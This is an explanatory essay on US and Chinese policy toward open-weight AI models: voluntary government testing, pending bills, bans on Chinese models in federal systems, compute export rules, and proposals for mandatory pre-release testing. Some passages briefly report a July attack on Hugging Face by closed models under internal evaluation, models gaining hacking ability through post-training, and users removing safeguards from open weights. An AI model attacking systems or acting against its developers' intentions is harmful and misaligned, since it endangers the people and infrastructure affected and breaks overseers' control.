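Federal policy on open weights has moved from caution towards support. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and asked the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration reported in July 2024 that the evidence didn't justify restrictions. It didn't rule out future ones, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models and proposed giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power.

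Testing returned through voluntary agreements. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the government's testing centre, access to models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta, which later published the strongest American open-weight model, was not among the five companies.

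In June an executive order set up a voluntary programme for reviewing cutting-edge models. The White House said it had finalised the framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measurements or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about*), so outsiders cannot check which models it covers.

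Only unnamed sources have described how the framework treats open weights. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would fall outside the framework. The article doesn't make clear whether American open-weight models are exempt too.

The exemption matters less than it sounds. A voluntary programme could never have compelled Z.ai to submit GLM-5.3, and CAISI can test any open model once the weights are out, as it did with that one. The government does give up the chance to examine the model before release. H.R. 9363, an AI security bill that the House Science Committee approved 29–0, would have a similar effect, because it provides for voluntary agreements with the government only if the company isn't located in a "foreign adversary" (House Science Committee,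 2026).

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would give the Commerce Department two main tasks, according to its sponsor's announcement, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026): removing barriers to using American open models, and publishing assessments of models from foreign adversaries that cover data security, censorship, safeguards and help with weapons. The bill defines "qualified open models" by the nationality of whoever develops and releases them. As the announcement describes it, the bill sets no capability limit, so a dangerous American model could qualify for support.

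The bill is also at an early stage. Evans introduced it on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, and it passed a subcommittee on 1 September. The full committee, both chambers and the president would still have to approve it for it to become law.

### Restrictions on Chinese developers

American officials have considered restricting Chinese open-weight models since Kimi K3 came out in July, but they haven't imposed a general ban. One reported option was to punish Chinese developers for distilling American models by putting them on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The government had taken no such action by 15 October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons, and the listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models.

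The US government has restricted its own use of Chinese models. An order made public in October bans DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended banning all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The recommendations are not legally binding.

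The chairmen's report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei telecoms equipment. American carriers installed the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. A model is harder to trace, since a company can download it, rename it and build it into other products.

That argument supports limiting what government agencies install, but not a rule about misuse. The report also describes attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. A ban on government use would not have stopped that attacker.

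A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November may affect future open models more than any other measure, though it doesn't mention them. It requires licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Some operators already providing such services need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

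Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said that Moonshot's Kimi K4 could be delayed until around mid-2027 and Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. But in late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing base model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on computing mainly hurt the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. GLM-5.3 gained its hacking skill in post-training, so even if the rule delays the next large model, it might not delay the next dangerous one.

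China's policy favours open release. The House report says its cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". *GT Voice: Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the state-run Global Times, accuses Washington of double standards for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. China's 2023 generative AI rules apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues find that the rules deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights rather than tests for dangerous abilities. China's support for open release may not last, since the House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

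### Compute, company size or tested ability

Lawmakers can attach duties to the computing used to train a model, the size of the company that made it, or what the model can do in tests. Each would misjudge some open-weight models if used alone:

| Where the law draws the line | Open-weight model it wrongly catches | Open-weight model it wrongly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2.5 |
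| Developer's revenue above $500 million | Muse Glimmer | GLM-5.3 |
| Ability in tests before release | Kimi K3, if the test ignores alarms | GLM-5.2, if nobody retrains it for the test |

Developers can estimate training compute in advance, so they know roughly where a model will fall relative to a compute threshold before training starts. But the threshold covers Llama, a 2024 model that newer open models have long since overtaken, and misses Kimi K2.5, a stronger model that was trained more efficiently. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ floating-point operations would exempt Llama and still not cover Kimi K2.5.

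A company's size is a better guide to whether it can afford the paperwork than to how dangerous its models are. A rule based only on revenue would cover Meta's Glimmer, a small model, because Meta's revenue is high. A $500 million threshold would have missed Z.ai's GLM-5.3, despite its skill at hacking, unless the company's revenue grew more than elevenfold in 2025. Z.ai's prospectus put its 2024 revenue at about 312 million yuan, or $43 million. California and New York avoid covering small models like Glimmer by requiring high compute as well as high revenue, but a model that falls below either threshold escapes the heavier duties.

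Tested ability is the measure closest to what lawmakers are trying to control, but the result depends on the test. Kimi K3 succeeded once against a simulated network with no defenses, and a regulator that counted that success might restrict a model that would have set off alarms in a real company. Testing only the released version risks the opposite error of underestimating the model. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2 into the far more dangerous GLM-5.3 through post-training alone, so a regulator has to attempt some of that training itself to learn what GLM-5.2's weights make possible.

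I would use compute to decide which models regulators look at first and tested ability to decide what developers may do with them. Company size could determine who pays for the tests. A law also needs some way to cover a small or cheaply trained model that clearly specializes in hacking or biology. The EU can do this in principle, because it has the power to add models below its threshold.

### Mandatory testing before release

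The tests that Amodei called for in his July statement for Anthropic would be mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. (Alignment risks are those of a model acting against its developers' intentions.)

His statement doesn't say where "sufficiently capable" begins or what happens to a model that fails. A Senate bill, S. 2938, shows what a strict version might look like. According to the bill tracker Congress Docket, developers of advanced systems would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

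Any such law has to decide which models to test before knowing the results. A regulator could first screen models by compute and quick public tests, then fine-tune those above the threshold to find the worst they can do. Even if the same rule applied to open and closed models, a closed model might pass because of its developer's filters while the same weights fail as an open release.

Critics object that testing will protect large companies from competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, is among those who see a danger of regulatory capture, where rules serve the companies they are supposed to control. If a full set of tests cost $1 million, it would add 0.2% to a $500 million training budget and 20% to a $5 million one.

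Exempting weaker models, as Amodei proposes, answers much of this objection. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) calls such an exemption the right structure, but adds that AI laboratories shouldn't set the thresholds alone. A small team that builds a dangerous model would still need to have it tested, and a government institute could do that at public expense.

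Lawmakers may create a harder problem by copying duties designed for closed models, such as monitoring all users or recalling a faulty version. Imposing these duties on every capable model would in effect ban open release. A fairer rule would require open developers to do more before release, while they still have control, and require hosting companies to monitor their own customers. Private use would still be unmonitored, so developers would have to assume in pre-release testing that some users will remove every safeguard.

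Mishcon de Reya also points out that the July attack on Hugging Face came from closed models under internal evaluation. A test required before release would come too late to prevent that kind of accident. The attack is a reason to regulate dangerous experiments inside laboratories in addition to testing models that the public will download.

The most serious objection is that a national law can't stop a foreign developer from publishing weights. The EU claims authority over foreign developers that offer models in its market, and the United States could bar American hosts from serving untested models. Either measure would reduce ordinary commercial use, but a criminal group could still download the weights. Amodei accepts that testing would therefore have to be global.

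A testing requirement that applied only in the United States would delay American open models while Chinese ones came out on schedule, which could push users towards the untested Chinese models. It would still cover most of the strongest systems, because American companies lead the frontier. Testing these systems could also show defenders what open models are likely to do some months later.

Leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours competition in AI, proposes granting this protection only to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. This would also give developers a reason to release safe models,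 whereas most of the other proposals would at most make them hold back dangerous ones.
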